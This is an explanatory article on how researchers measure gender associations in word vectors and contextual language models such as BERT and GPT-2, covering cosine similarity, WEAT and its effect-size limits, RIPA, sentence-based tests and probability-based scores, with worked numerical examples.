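# Measuring gender associations in contextual word embeddings across layers and contexts

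## What is a gender association in a language model's internal vectors?

A word has a gender association in a language model when its internal representation tends to lie measurably closer to male words, such as *he* and *brother*, than to female words, such as *she* and *sister*, or the other way round. Language models learn to predict words from large amounts of text, and they represent every word as a list of numbers, called a vector. Because people wrote the text, the numbers reflect how people write about men and women. The best-known early measurements, from 2016, were of systems that gave each word one fixed vector. From 2019, researchers adapted these measurements to models such as BERT and GPT-2, which compute a new vector for a word in every sentence. In *Gender Bias in Transformer Models*, Nemani, Joel and colleagues (2023) give the usual example that *nurse* may lie closer to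 female words and *engineer* to male ones, a pattern that software for screening job applications could pick up.

### Words as lists of numbers

Words that appear near similar words tend to have similar meanings, and word vectors represent this pattern with numbers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give an example in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, using counts from Wikipedia text. *Digital* appears near *pie* 5 times and near *computer* 1,670 times. For *information* the counts are 5 and 3,325, and for *cherry* they are 442 and 2. Each pair of counts can be drawn on a graph as an arrow from the point where the axes meet, and that arrow, or the list of numbers that defines it, is a vector. The arrows for *digital* and *information* point in almost the same direction, while the arrow for *cherry* is nearly at right angles to both.

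Cosine similarity puts a number on this. Multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add up the products (the sum is the dot product), and divide by the lengths of both vectors:

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{v\cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

The result is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. With the two counts above, *digital* and *information* score just under 1, and *cherry* and *information* score about 0.006. Without the division, frequent words would look similar to nearly everything because their vectors are longer.

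In an invented two-dimensional example, *he* is at (4, 1), *she* is at (1, 4) and *nurse* is at (2, 3). The cosine of *nurse* with *she* is 14/(√13·√17), or 0.94, and with *he* it is 11/(√13·√17), or 0.74. The difference of 0.20 towards *she* is the gender association of *nurse* in this toy space. Real measurements average the cosines over several male and several female words, and the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) then compares the average association of two lists of target words.

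Real vectors, such as those produced by the programs word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014), contain a few hundred numbers, none of which has a clear meaning on its own. Word2vec starts with random vectors. As it goes through a large body of text, it moves each word's vector towards those of the words around it and away from those of randomly chosen words. Two words that share neighbours can therefore end up with similar vectors even if they never appear side by side.

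Word2vec and GloVe vectors are static embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. The vector for *nurse* covers both the hospital job and the verb, as in nursing a baby, and the verb could pull it towards female words for a reason that has little to do with employment. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) had the same problem with first names such as *Will*, which is also a verb. When they tested names that both men and women bear, they discarded the 20% of vectors that looked least like names.

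A contextual embedding is the vector that a language model computes for a word in one sentence, at one layer, or processing step. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, tested how well a fixed vector could replace a word's contextual vectors in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. On average, the fixed vector accounted for less than 5% of the variation in a word's vectors, after a correction for the tendency of all the vectors in a layer to point in similar directions. The vectors also did not fall into a small number of dictionary senses. The phrase "the gender association of *nurse* in BERT" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the sentence and the layer.

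### One word on its way through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Take the sentence "The nurse said that she was tired."

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Google's BERT model has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). A common word like *nurse* is normally one token, but the software splits rarer words into subword pieces. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) gives the example of *scrolling*, which becomes *scroll* and *##ing*, with the hash signs marking a continuation. A split word has several vectors, so the researcher must choose one or combine them.

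In *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023), An and Rudinger collected 5,748 first names from the United States and found that tokenizers were more likely to keep male names and White names as a single token than other names. When they held the number of tokens constant, models still treated the names of different groups differently, so splitting does not explain all of the difference.

The model then looks up each token's vector in a table learned in training and adds a second vector for the token's position in the text. BERT adds a third, which marks whether the token belongs to the first or the second of two passages. Researchers often call this input "layer 0". It contains no information about the neighbouring words, so *nurse* enters every sentence with the same vector apart from its position. Ethayarajh used layer 0 as the baseline for that reason.

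From there the layers take over. In each one, a calculation named attention mixes information from other tokens into the vector for *nurse*. Jurafsky and Martin give a simplified form of it:

$$a_i=\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}\,x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the current vector of the token at position $j$. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ increases with how well that vector matches the one at position $i$, and the weights add up to 1. The layer adds the result to the existing vector for *nurse*, then adds the output of a small network that processes each token separately. Each layer therefore builds on the vector from the layer before it.

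The vector has the same number of entries at every layer, so cosines can be computed at any depth. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, so a single occurrence of *nurse* yields 13 vectors, including the input. The 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 126 layers and 16,384 numbers per vector, so it yields 127 vectors. Each of these vectors could give a different gender association.

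In the last step, a model such as GPT-2 or Llama predicts the next token. It takes the top-layer vector of the last token so far, scores every token in the vocabulary against it, and converts the scores into probabilities. After "The nurse said that", the model computes the probabilities of *she* and *he* from the vector of *that*. The vectors of *nurse* contribute only through attention in the layers below, so a strong female association in them need not produce a strong preference for *she*.

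BERT is an encoder, so its attention covers the words on both sides of a token. Devlin and colleagues trained it by selecting 15% of the tokens in each text, masking most of them, and having the model predict the originals. GPT-2 and Llama are decoders, whose attention covers only the words to the left. This difference affects gender measurements because the vector for *nurse* in the example can include information from the later *she* in BERT but not in GPT-2. Changing *she* to *he* would therefore leave GPT-2's vector for *nurse* unchanged.

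ELMo, which appears in many of the early studies, is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. It processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a running state forward. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters et al., 2018) describes ELMo as a combination of two networks, one running left to right and the other right to left, each two layers deep. ELMo builds its input from a word's characters, so even a rare word has a single vector at each layer. In *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019) chose ELMo over BERT to avoid having to reassemble words from pieces.

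### The word lists

To measure a gender association, researchers need words that represent "male", "female" and the concepts they suspect are associated with one gender. Most studies reuse a few word lists, the oldest of which come from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, a person uses two keys to sort words as fast as possible. For example, one key might be for female names and family words, and the other for male names and career words. The person then repeats the task with the pairings switched. Psychologists take the difference in speed between the two rounds as a measure of how closely the person links the concepts.

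In an online version with 38,797 usable participants, people linked female names with family more than with career. In another, with 28,108 participants, people linked female terms with the arts more than with mathematics, and a laboratory study of 83 people found a similar pattern for the arts and the sciences. Caliskan and colleagues applied the word lists from these studies to word vectors and added a list of 50 occupations.

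| Comparison | Male words | Female words | Words tested against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | John, Paul, Mike, Kevin | Amy, Joan, Lisa, Sarah | executive, salary, office; parents, wedding, relatives |
| Maths and arts | man, boy, brother, he | woman, girl, sister, she | algebra, geometry, equations; poetry, dance, sculpture |
| Science and arts | father, uncle, grandfather, he | mother, aunt, grandmother, she | physics, NASA, Einstein; Shakespeare, symphony, drama |
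| Occupations | man, boy, brother, he | woman, girl, sister, she | engineer, plumber, nurse, librarian |

Apart from the occupations, each full list has only eight words, so a single odd choice can affect the result. The science list includes Einstein, and because he was a man, his name could draw that list towards male words whatever the text implies about physics. Shakespeare's name in the arts list may counteract this effect. *Joan* is among the female names, but it also appears in the list of names for both sexes that Caliskan and colleagues drew from the 1990 US census.

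Later studies vary the method. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) compares occupations with male and female first names instead of words like *he* and *she*. The occupations come from WinoBias, a set of test sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. Basta and colleagues used word pairs such as *she* and *he* or *girl* and *boy* to estimate a gender direction, a line in the vector space along which male and female words separate.

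Caliskan and colleagues caution that their effect sizes can't be interpreted in the same way as those from the Implicit Association Test, because their "subjects" are words rather than people. A newer adaptation of the test measures what a model writes, which can differ from the associations in its vectors. In the version used in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers prompt a model to label each word in a list with one of two groups, then count how often the labels follow the stereotype.

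### What a high score can reflect

The vector for *actress* lies near the vector for *she* because an actress is a woman, and a model without that association would not have learned what the word means. *Receptionist* might get the same score, though its definition doesn't mention gender. A high score alone therefore can't show whether an association comes from a word's meaning, the make-up of the workforce or a stereotype, or whether it harms anyone. Word lists often mix words that are gendered by definition with words that are associated with a gender for other reasons. For example, the strongly female words that Basta and colleagues took from earlier work include both *bridal* and *diet*, though only *bridal* is about women by definition.

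The gender associations of occupation words clearly reflect employment statistics to some extent. Caliskan and colleagues compared the female association of 50 occupation words in GloVe with the percentage of women in those jobs in 2015 US figures, and found a correlation of 0.90. The vectors ranked the occupations in roughly the same order as the labour market. But the correlation doesn't show whether the vectors exaggerate the gaps between male and female jobs, because it would still be 0.90 if they exaggerated every gap by the same factor.

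A language model trained on news text learns who gets written about, which is related to who does each job but is not the same thing. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports 5.3 million male pronouns and 1.6 million female ones in the news text used to train ELMo. Even stereotypically female occupations occurred with male pronouns more often than with female ones, 81,000 times against 36,000. Because female pronouns are rarer, the expected pattern appears only in the rates, which are about 2.3 of these co-occurrences per hundred female pronouns and 1.5 per hundred male ones.

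A stereotype is a general belief about what men and women are like or are suited to. Even when it agrees with the statistics, it can be wrong about the person in a given sentence. In "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake", a WinoBias sentence that Zhao and colleagues quote, the pronoun refers to the secretary because the person corrected is the one who made the mistake, and it would still do so if it were *he*. Showing that a model relies on a stereotype requires a comparison of this kind, using a sentence in which the usual gender of the job suggests one referent and the events suggest another. Measuring the distance between two lists of words does not provide that comparison.

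A model's gender associations cause harm only when they affect a person. Nemani and colleagues sort such harms into denigration, stereotyping and under-representation, and they describe an Amazon hiring tool reported in 2018. The company had trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. The tool marked down applications that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports teams, and Amazon abandoned it. The tool's rankings put the women at a disadvantage, and an association score for its vectors could at most have given someone a reason to check those rankings. Psychologists face a similar gap between association scores and behavior in people. Caliskan and colleagues cite a 2016 laboratory study in which scores on the Implicit Association Test did not predict how cooperatively the participants behaved.

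## How does the association test for fixed word vectors work?

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures whether two lists of target words differ in how close they are to two lists of attribute words. Caliskan and colleagues published it in *Science* in April 2017 as a counterpart to the Implicit Association Test. It uses the cosine similarity of two vectors in place of a person's reaction time. Researchers still use and extend it, and *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) lists versions for whole sentences and for speech models.

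### From four lists to one number

The test needs two target lists of equal size, X and Y, and two attribute lists, A and B. To compare the sciences with the arts, for example, X holds science words, Y holds arts words, A holds male terms and B holds female terms. The association of a single word $w$ is its average cosine with the male terms minus its average cosine with the female terms:

$$h(w)=\bar c_A(w)-\bar c_B(w)$$

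Here $\bar c_A(w)$ is the average cosine of $w$ with the words in A, and $\bar c_B(w)$ is its average cosine with the words in B. A positive value means that the word lies closer to the male terms. In an invented example, X contains *engineer*, with an association of 0.12, and *physicist*, with 0.08. Y contains *nurse*, with −0.10, and *dancer*, with −0.06. The test statistic is the sum of the associations in X minus the sum in Y:

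$$T=\sum_{x\in X}h(x)-\sum_{y\in Y}h(y)$$

Here it is 0.20 − (−0.16), or 0.36. That figure is hard to judge alone because it grows with the length of the lists and no agreed threshold defines a large difference in cosines. Caliskan and colleagues therefore report a p-value and an effect size.

The p-value comes from a permutation test. The researcher keeps the four associations fixed, divides the words into two new lists of two in every possible way, and recomputes the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of splits with a statistic larger than the original one. (In their prose, Caliskan and colleagues describe the shuffled words as attribute words, but their formula shuffles the targets.) Four words allow six splits:

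| Words in X | Words in Y | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| engineer, physicist | nurse, dancer | 0.36 |
| engineer, dancer | physicist, nurse | 0.08 |
| engineer, nurse | physicist, dancer | 0.00 |
| physicist, dancer | engineer, nurse | 0.00 |
| physicist, nurse | engineer, dancer | −0.08 |
| nurse, dancer | engineer, physicist | −0.36 |

No split exceeds 0.36, so the formula gives a p-value of exactly zero, which is absurd for a test on four words. In the supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May and colleagues (2019) also count splits that tie with the original. The original split ties with itself, so p becomes 1/6, or about 0.17, the lowest value possible with four words. Two lists of eight words allow 12,870 splits, so the lowest possible p-value is about 0.00008.

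According to the same supplement, Caliskan and colleagues instead avoided the zero by drawing 100,000 random splits, fitting a normal curve to the results and taking the p-value from its tail. May and colleagues found that their data did not always follow a normal curve, so they counted the splits directly.

The effect size, $d$, is the difference between the two lists' mean associations, divided by the standard deviation of the associations of all the target words:

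$$d=\frac{\bar h_X-\bar h_Y}{\operatorname{sd}(h)}$$

Here $\bar h_X$ and $\bar h_Y$ are the two mean associations. In the example, the means are 0.10 and −0.08, so the gap is 0.18. The population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of words, is 0.092 and gives a $d$ of 1.95. The sample standard deviation, which divides by one fewer, is 0.106 and gives 1.69. Caliskan and colleagues used the sample version. With sixteen target words, the two versions of $d$ differ by only about 3%, but the difference is larger for very short lists, so a paper that uses them needs to specify the version.

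Swapping X and Y reverses the sign of $d$. If $d$ is negative and the one-sided p-value is above 0.95, the association is significant in the opposite direction from the one the researcher expected (*Global Voices, Local Biases*, 2023). The same paper also adapts the test statistic to target lists of different lengths.

### The original results

Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, and repeated it on word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion tokens of Google News. All three gender comparisons came out in the stereotypical direction for both sets of vectors. They rounded most of the p-values up to the next power of ten.

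| Comparison | GloVe: d | GloVe: p | word2vec: d | word2vec: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names, with career and family | 1.81 | 0.001 | 1.89 | 0.0001 |
| Maths and arts, with male and female terms | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.97 | 0.027 |
| Science and arts, with male and female terms | 1.24 | 0.01 | 1.24 | 0.01 |

The rows differ in which lists are the targets and which are the attributes. In the career test, the names are the targets, so the association of *John* is its average cosine similarity with words like *salary* minus its average with words like *wedding*. In the other two tests, the school subjects are the targets and the gendered words are the attributes.

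GloVe and word2vec agree, so the results are unlikely to be a quirk of one program or one body of text. They could still be a quirk of the word lists, which were the same both times.

The p-values add little to the effect sizes. For two lists of eight words, random splits produce values of $d$ with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A $d$ of 1.06 is therefore 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and a normal curve puts 1.7% of splits beyond it, close to the reported p-value of 0.018. Psychologists conventionally call an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* repeats these thresholds for WEAT. These labels can be misleading, because with eight words per list, about one random split in eighteen reaches 0.8 and about one in six reaches 0.5.

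*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by simulation. Every simulated similarity was random noise centred on zero, so no real association existed, yet about 38% of the samples gave a score at least as extreme as one that had looked large in the paper's worked example. The paper attributes this to double averaging. WEAT averages the cosines for each word and then averages across words, so the standard deviation in $d$ leaves out the variation among the individual cosines. An association of 0.12 for *engineer* counts the same whether its cosines with the eight male terms are nearly equal or widely scattered.

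Short lists are still a problem in recent work. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) applies a WEAT-style permutation test to a few directions in the internal vectors of four language models, to see whether directions that change behaviour cluster separately from those that change self-reports. The effect sizes range from 1.65 to 1.80, and p is 0.049 in all four models. The p-values would be identical if each test had reached the lowest value possible with so few directions, and the researchers base their argument on the size and consistency of the effect rather than on significance.

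### What the effect size measures

The effect size can't exceed 2, a limit that Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) mention in a footnote to *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the first draft of the *Science* article. This is because the gap between the lists also adds to the standard deviation in the denominator. When the lists are the same length, the variance of all the associations is the variance within the lists plus the square of half the gap. In the four-word example, that is 0.0004 + 0.0081 = 0.0085. The standard deviation is never smaller than half the gap, so $d$ reaches 2 only when the associations don't vary within either list.

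With the sample standard deviation and sixteen words, the maximum falls to 1.94. The career results of 1.81 and 1.89 are close to it, so a stronger association could barely have raised them. An ordinary Cohen's d, the measure psychologists' labels come from, has no maximum because it divides by the spread within the groups. For the four invented words, it would be 6.4.

Changing the four associations shows what $d$ responds to. The values below use the population standard deviation.

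| Change | engineer, physicist | nurse, dancer | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12, 0.08 | −0.10, −0.06 | 0.18 | 1.95 |
| Divide everything by ten | 0.012, 0.008 | −0.010, −0.006 | 0.018 | 1.95 |
| Add 0.20 to everything | 0.32, 0.28 | 0.10, 0.14 | 0.18 | 1.95 |
| Raise *engineer* to 0.40 | 0.40, 0.08 | −0.10, −0.06 | 0.32 | 1.63 |

Dividing every association by ten leaves $d$ unchanged, so $d$ measures how consistently the lists separate rather than how far apart they are. This matters for debiasing research, which tries to remove gender associations from vectors. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) treats an effect size nearer zero as a sign that a stereotype has weakened. By that standard, a method that shrank every association to a tenth of its size would appear to have had no effect.

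Adding 0.20 to every association also leaves $d$ unchanged, although *nurse* and *dancer* now lie closer to the male terms. A high score for science and arts could therefore mean that science words lean male, that arts words lean female, or that both lean the same way to different degrees. Because the score is relative to all four lists, only the separate associations show which case applies.

Raising *engineer* to 0.40 makes the stereotype stronger in the ordinary sense, but $d$ falls because *engineer* now differs more from *physicist*. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that $d$ reaches its maximum when all the words in X share one association value and all the words in Y share another, however small the difference between the two values.

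A low score is even harder to interpret. If X held *engineer* and *nurse*, and Y held *physicist* and *dancer*, both lists would have a mean of 0.01 and $d$ would be zero, even though each word's association was unchanged. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) makes the same point about WEAT as a statistical test, that it can confirm a stereotype the researcher suspects but can't prove that none exists. Schröder and colleagues conclude that WEAT isn't adequate for comparing models or evaluating debiasing methods, though they consider it useful for showing that a particular bias is present.

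### Scoring one word at a time

For occupations, Caliskan and colleagues wanted a score for each word that they could compare with employment figures. Their Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT) has only one target list and scores each word in it separately:

$$s(w,A,B)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\operatorname{sd}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

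The numerator is the same as in WEAT. The denominator is the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all sixteen gendered terms, so the score again stays between about −2 and 2. It is high when nearly all the terms of one gender are closer to the word than nearly all the terms of the other. A regression then tests how well the scores predict a fact about the world, such as the percentage of women in each job.

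The official job titles often had several words, but each vector covered a single word. Caliskan and colleagues replaced such titles with a broader one-word term, for example *engineer* for "chemical engineer", and dropped the titles they could not replace. The 0.90 correlation between GloVe scores and the percentage of women comes from the remaining 50 occupations. For first names used by both sexes, the correlation with the 1990 census was 0.84, which the researchers suggest may be lower because the census data are old. The GloVe and word2vec scores for occupations had a correlation of 0.88.

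This is stronger evidence than the WEAT results in one respect, because WEFAT compares its scores with independently collected government statistics. The WEAT effect size for science and arts can't be checked against anything outside the vectors. But the WEFAT scores don't show how large each association is, because the test divides by the standard deviation.

### The objection that WEAT overestimates bias

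*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) argues from two proofs about word2vec and GloVe that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

One proof shows that differences in word frequency can create an association in WEAT. In these systems, the dot product of two vectors reflects how often the words occur together, and a vector's length depends on how common its word is. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both vectors' lengths. Suppose *door* occurs equally often with a male word and a female word, so its vector, which has length 1, has a dot product of 2 with each. If the male word's vector has length 4 and the female word's has length 5, the cosines are 0.50 and 0.40. WEAT would then give *door* a male association of 0.10 entirely because the two gendered words differ in frequency.

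The other proof shows that with a single target word on each side, $d$ must be 2 or −2 whatever the words are, because the standard deviation is half the difference between the two associations. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this to produce contradictory results. *Door* was more male than *curtain* when the attributes were *masculine* and *feminine*, but more female when they were *man* and *woman*. Both results had the maximum effect size of 2 and a p-value of 0.

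As a replacement they propose the relational inner product association (RIPA). It takes the difference between the vectors of a male word $x$ and a female word $y$, scales that difference to length 1, and computes its dot product with the vector of the word of interest:

$$\mathrm{RIPA}(w)=w\cdot\frac{x-y}{\lVert x-y\rVert}$$

When there are several gender pairs, the method uses the main direction their differences share. Unlike cosine similarity, RIPA depends on the length of the word's vector. If *he* is at (4, 1), *she* at (1, 4) and *nurse* at (2, 3), the RIPA of *nurse* is −0.71, on the female side. Doubling the vector of *nurse* to (4, 6) leaves its cosine similarities unchanged but doubles its RIPA to −1.41.

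RIPA can be interpreted in terms of the training text. For word2vec, if the vectors reproduce the text's word counts perfectly, RIPA is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the word's probability of occurring near $x$ to its probability of occurring near $y$. Researchers can therefore compare the association in the vectors with the one in the text, which WEAT doesn't allow.

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared gender associations in Wikipedia text with those in word2vec vectors trained on it. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average association strength hardly changed, from 0.125 in the text to 0.119 in the vectors. It rose from 0.253 to 0.450 for 68 stereotyped words, and from 0.231 to 0.522 for 164 words that are gendered by definition, such as *queen*. *Nurse* went from −0.190 to −1.047, while *doctor* moved closer to neutral. So word2vec strengthened many existing associations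 but did not make the vocabulary as a whole more gendered.

### How far the objection carries

The contradictory results for *door* and *curtain* come from a test with only two words, which is too few for serious use. Two words allow only two splits, and the p-value is 0 because the formula ignores ties. If ties count, the lowest possible p-value is 0.5, so neither result is significant. With eight words per list, $d$ comes close to 2 only if the words within each list behave alike, so the high career scores are not an automatic result of using so few words.

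The frequency argument applies to lists of any length, but Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that it matters less for gender, because pairs such as *man* and *woman* are about equally common in most texts. Pronouns may be an exception, because Zhao and colleagues counted more than three male pronouns for every female one in ELMo's training text, and *he*, *him* and *his* are three of the eight male terms in the maths test. But the squared length of a vector changes with the logarithm of the word's frequency, so a threefold difference in frequency changes the length by much less than a factor of three.

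The frequency of the target words can also skew the test. Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023) found in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* that common words tended to get male scores in both word2vec and GloVe, and that rare words tended to get female scores in GloVe. The pattern persisted after they shuffled the words of the text, which destroys any real association between a word and a gender. A comparison of common occupations with rare ones could therefore show a gender difference even if the text contains no stereotype.

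The claim that WEAT depends on the chosen words has the best support, but it also applies to RIPA. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected the choice of gender pair to have little effect on RIPA, as long as the pairs have roughly the same difference vector. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tested this on 320 professions with ten gender pairs. They measured how well the pairs agreed on which professions were male or female, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. RIPA scored 0.42, and WEAT's single-word association scored 0.45. Under RIPA, *surgeon* was male with the pair *she* and *he* but female with *woman* and *man*. Both measures were computed with one pair at a time, so the results don't show how much averaging over eight words per list would help.

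The two measures also rank words similarly. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, report a correlation of 0.923 between them across target words. They trained each type of vector 32 times from different random starting points and found that most scores were stable. The maths, arts, science, career and family lists were also mostly internally consistent, which gives some support for averaging over their words.

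Schröder and colleagues defend cosine similarity as a measure of bias. If a program compares documents by cosine, vector length doesn't affect its output, so a bias score that includes length would measure something irrelevant to that output. They accept that WEAT can overestimate bias but show that it can also underestimate it when the associations within a list vary.

RIPA also has practical limits. It requires matched pairs such as *man* and *woman*, but career and family words such as *salary* have no such counterparts. It has no significance test, because Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the reliability of an association depends on how often the words occur together in the training text, which can't be determined from the vectors alone. Its interpretation as a ratio of probabilities relies on the mathematics of word2vec and GloVe, so it does not automatically apply to the vectors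 inside a transformer.

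## How is the test applied to models that give a word a new vector in each sentence?

To run WEAT on a language model such as BERT, a researcher must put each word in a sentence and decide which of the resulting vectors to use. Three groups published different solutions in 2019. One compared vectors of whole sentences, another compared vectors of the word inside its sentence, and the third compared the probabilities that the model gives to words like *he* and *she*. The scores often disagreed, partly because of a programming error that became known in 2022.

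### Comparing whole sentences

May, Wang and colleagues introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019). They replaced each word in the WEAT lists with several short sentences, turned each sentence into one vector, and applied the WEAT formula to those vectors. Each first name went into eight sentences, including "This is John.", "John is here." and "The person's name is John." They gave the sentences as little meaning of their own as possible ("semantically bleached") so that any difference between the vectors for "This is John." and "This is Amy." would come from the names.

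There is no standard way to turn a sentence into a vector. For BERT, researchers have used the top-layer vector of a marker that the software adds before the first word. For GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, they have used the vector of the last word, which can include information from everything before it. For ELMo, they have averaged the vectors of all the words and summed the results across layers.

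Three of the seven models tested (InferSent, GenSen and the Universal Sentence Encoder) were built to produce sentence vectors. The table gives the scores for male and female names with career and family words.

| Model | d | Significant at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the sentence | 1.74 | yes |
| InferSent | 1.69 | yes |
| GenSen | 1.63 | yes |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.83 | yes |
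| GPT | 0.35 | no |
| BERT-large | 0.08 | no |
| ELMo | −0.38 | no |

May and colleagues warned against concluding that the newer language models were less biased than the older systems. The test results suggested this, but they were inconsistent. The maths test and the science test have lists of the same size and measure nearly the same stereotype, so their p-values should be similar. For averaged GloVe vectors, both were 0.00001. For BERT, they were 0.00001 for maths and 0.14 for science, and for GPT, they were 0.89 for maths and 0.0001 for science. The results evidently depended on the particular words in the lists.

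The researchers also ran a WEAT test of whether flowers are associated with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, as almost any reader of English would expect. When they gave BERT the words alone, the effect size was 0.22 and not significant, compared with 1.50 for GloVe. With sentences, it rose to 0.62 and became significant. Because the test can miss such an obvious association, a low gender score is weak evidence that a model has no gender bias. May and colleagues concluded that SEAT, like WEAT, can detect the presence of bias but not its absence. They suggested that the templates might carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity might be a poor measure for these models.

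Using sentences also lowers the score needed for statistical significance. With eight vectors per list, a score must reach about 1.2 to be significant at the 1% level. Putting each of eight names in eight sentences gives 64 vectors per list. The standard deviation of scores from random splits then falls from 0.5 to 0.18, and a score of about 0.4 is enough. This probably explains why sentences produced more significant results than single words, even though the effect sizes tended to be smaller. But the permutation test treats eight sentences about John as eight independent pieces of evidence, which makes the p-values too low.

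### Comparing the word inside its sentence

Tan and Celis, in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the sentences and the formula but used the vector of the word of interest, such as *John* in "John is here." They argued that the rest of the sentence can obscure an association in the sentence vector. The vector of BERT's opening marker is an especially doubtful substitute for a name's vector, because BERT was trained to use the marker to judge whether one passage follows another, and the gender of a name rarely matters for that.

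The table shows how the scores changed from the sentence vector to the word vector.

| Model | Career and family | Science and arts | Names and occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | −0.74 → 0.67 | 0.11 → 1.02 | 0.30 → 0.98 |
| BERT-large | −0.57 → −0.04 | −0.16 → −0.08 | 0.51 → 0.67 |
| GPT | 1.04 → 1.07 | 0.89 → 1.03 | 1.74 → 0.10 |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 0.27 → 0.39 | −0.15 → 0.64 | 0.00 → 0.27 |
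| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | 0.25 → −0.26 | −0.15 → 0.67 | −0.27 → 0.43 |

For BERT-base, switching to the word vector changed the career score from contradicting the stereotype to agreeing with it, and raised the other two scores by 0.91 and 0.68. But GPT's occupation score fell from 1.74 to 0.10, and the larger GPT-2 model's career score went from positive to negative.

Across all their tests, which also covered race, disability and age, Tan and Celis found 93 cases in which at least one of the two vectors gave a significant result. Both vectors did so in 35 cases, only the word vector in 34, and only the sentence vector in 24. Tan and Celis recommend using both. The counts also suggest that the two tests can't both be good measures of the same thing, since they agreed in little more than a third of these cases.

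They also report that none of the negative gender scores was significant, but none could have been, because their permutation test checks only for associations in the expected direction. With 64 vectors per list, BERT-base's score of −0.74 is about four standard deviations below zero. A score of +0.74 would have counted as strong evidence for the stereotype, yet few people would take −0.74 as evidence that BERT links men with family.

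The templates also provide less variety in decoders such as GPT-2, where a word's vector contains information only from the words to its left. *John* has the same vector in "John is here.", "John is there." and "John is a person.", so the eight sentences yield only six different vectors.

### Comparing predictions instead of vectors

BERT learned by predicting masked words, so its predictions can also be used to measure an association. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, proposed a score based on the probabilities of gendered words in a masked position. To score *he* with *programmer*, they mask the first word of "He is a programmer" and record the probability of *he*. They then mask *programmer* as well and record the probability again. This second figure, the prior, reflects how likely *he* is in such a sentence whatever the job.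 The association is the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\text{assoc}(he,\ programmer)=\log\frac{P(he\mid\text{“\_\_\_ is a programmer”})}{P(he\mid\text{“\_\_\_ is a \_\_\_”})}$$

The bias score is the association for *he* minus the association for *she*. In an invented example, BERT gives *he* a probability of 0.60 and *she* 0.10 before "is a programmer", and the priors are 0.40 and 0.20. The association is log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 for *he* and log(0.10/0.20) = −0.69 for *she*. The bias score is therefore 1.10, which means the word *programmer* triples the odds of *he* over *she*.

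Dividing by the prior separates the effect of the job from a general preference for *he*. In an example from *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021), BERT gives *He* a probability of 0.615 in "___ is a doctor." That number alone doesn't show how much *doctor* contributed. But a general preference for *he* could itself be a bias, and Delobelle's group had counted it as one in an earlier study of a Dutch language model.

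Kurita and colleagues compared their score with WEAT on the same three gender stereotypes. Asterisks mark results significant at 0.01.

| Comparison | GloVe, cosine | BERT, cosine | BERT, probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1.81* | 0.50 | 1.13* |
| Maths and arts | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.85* |
| Science and arts | 1.25* | 0.88 | 0.96* |

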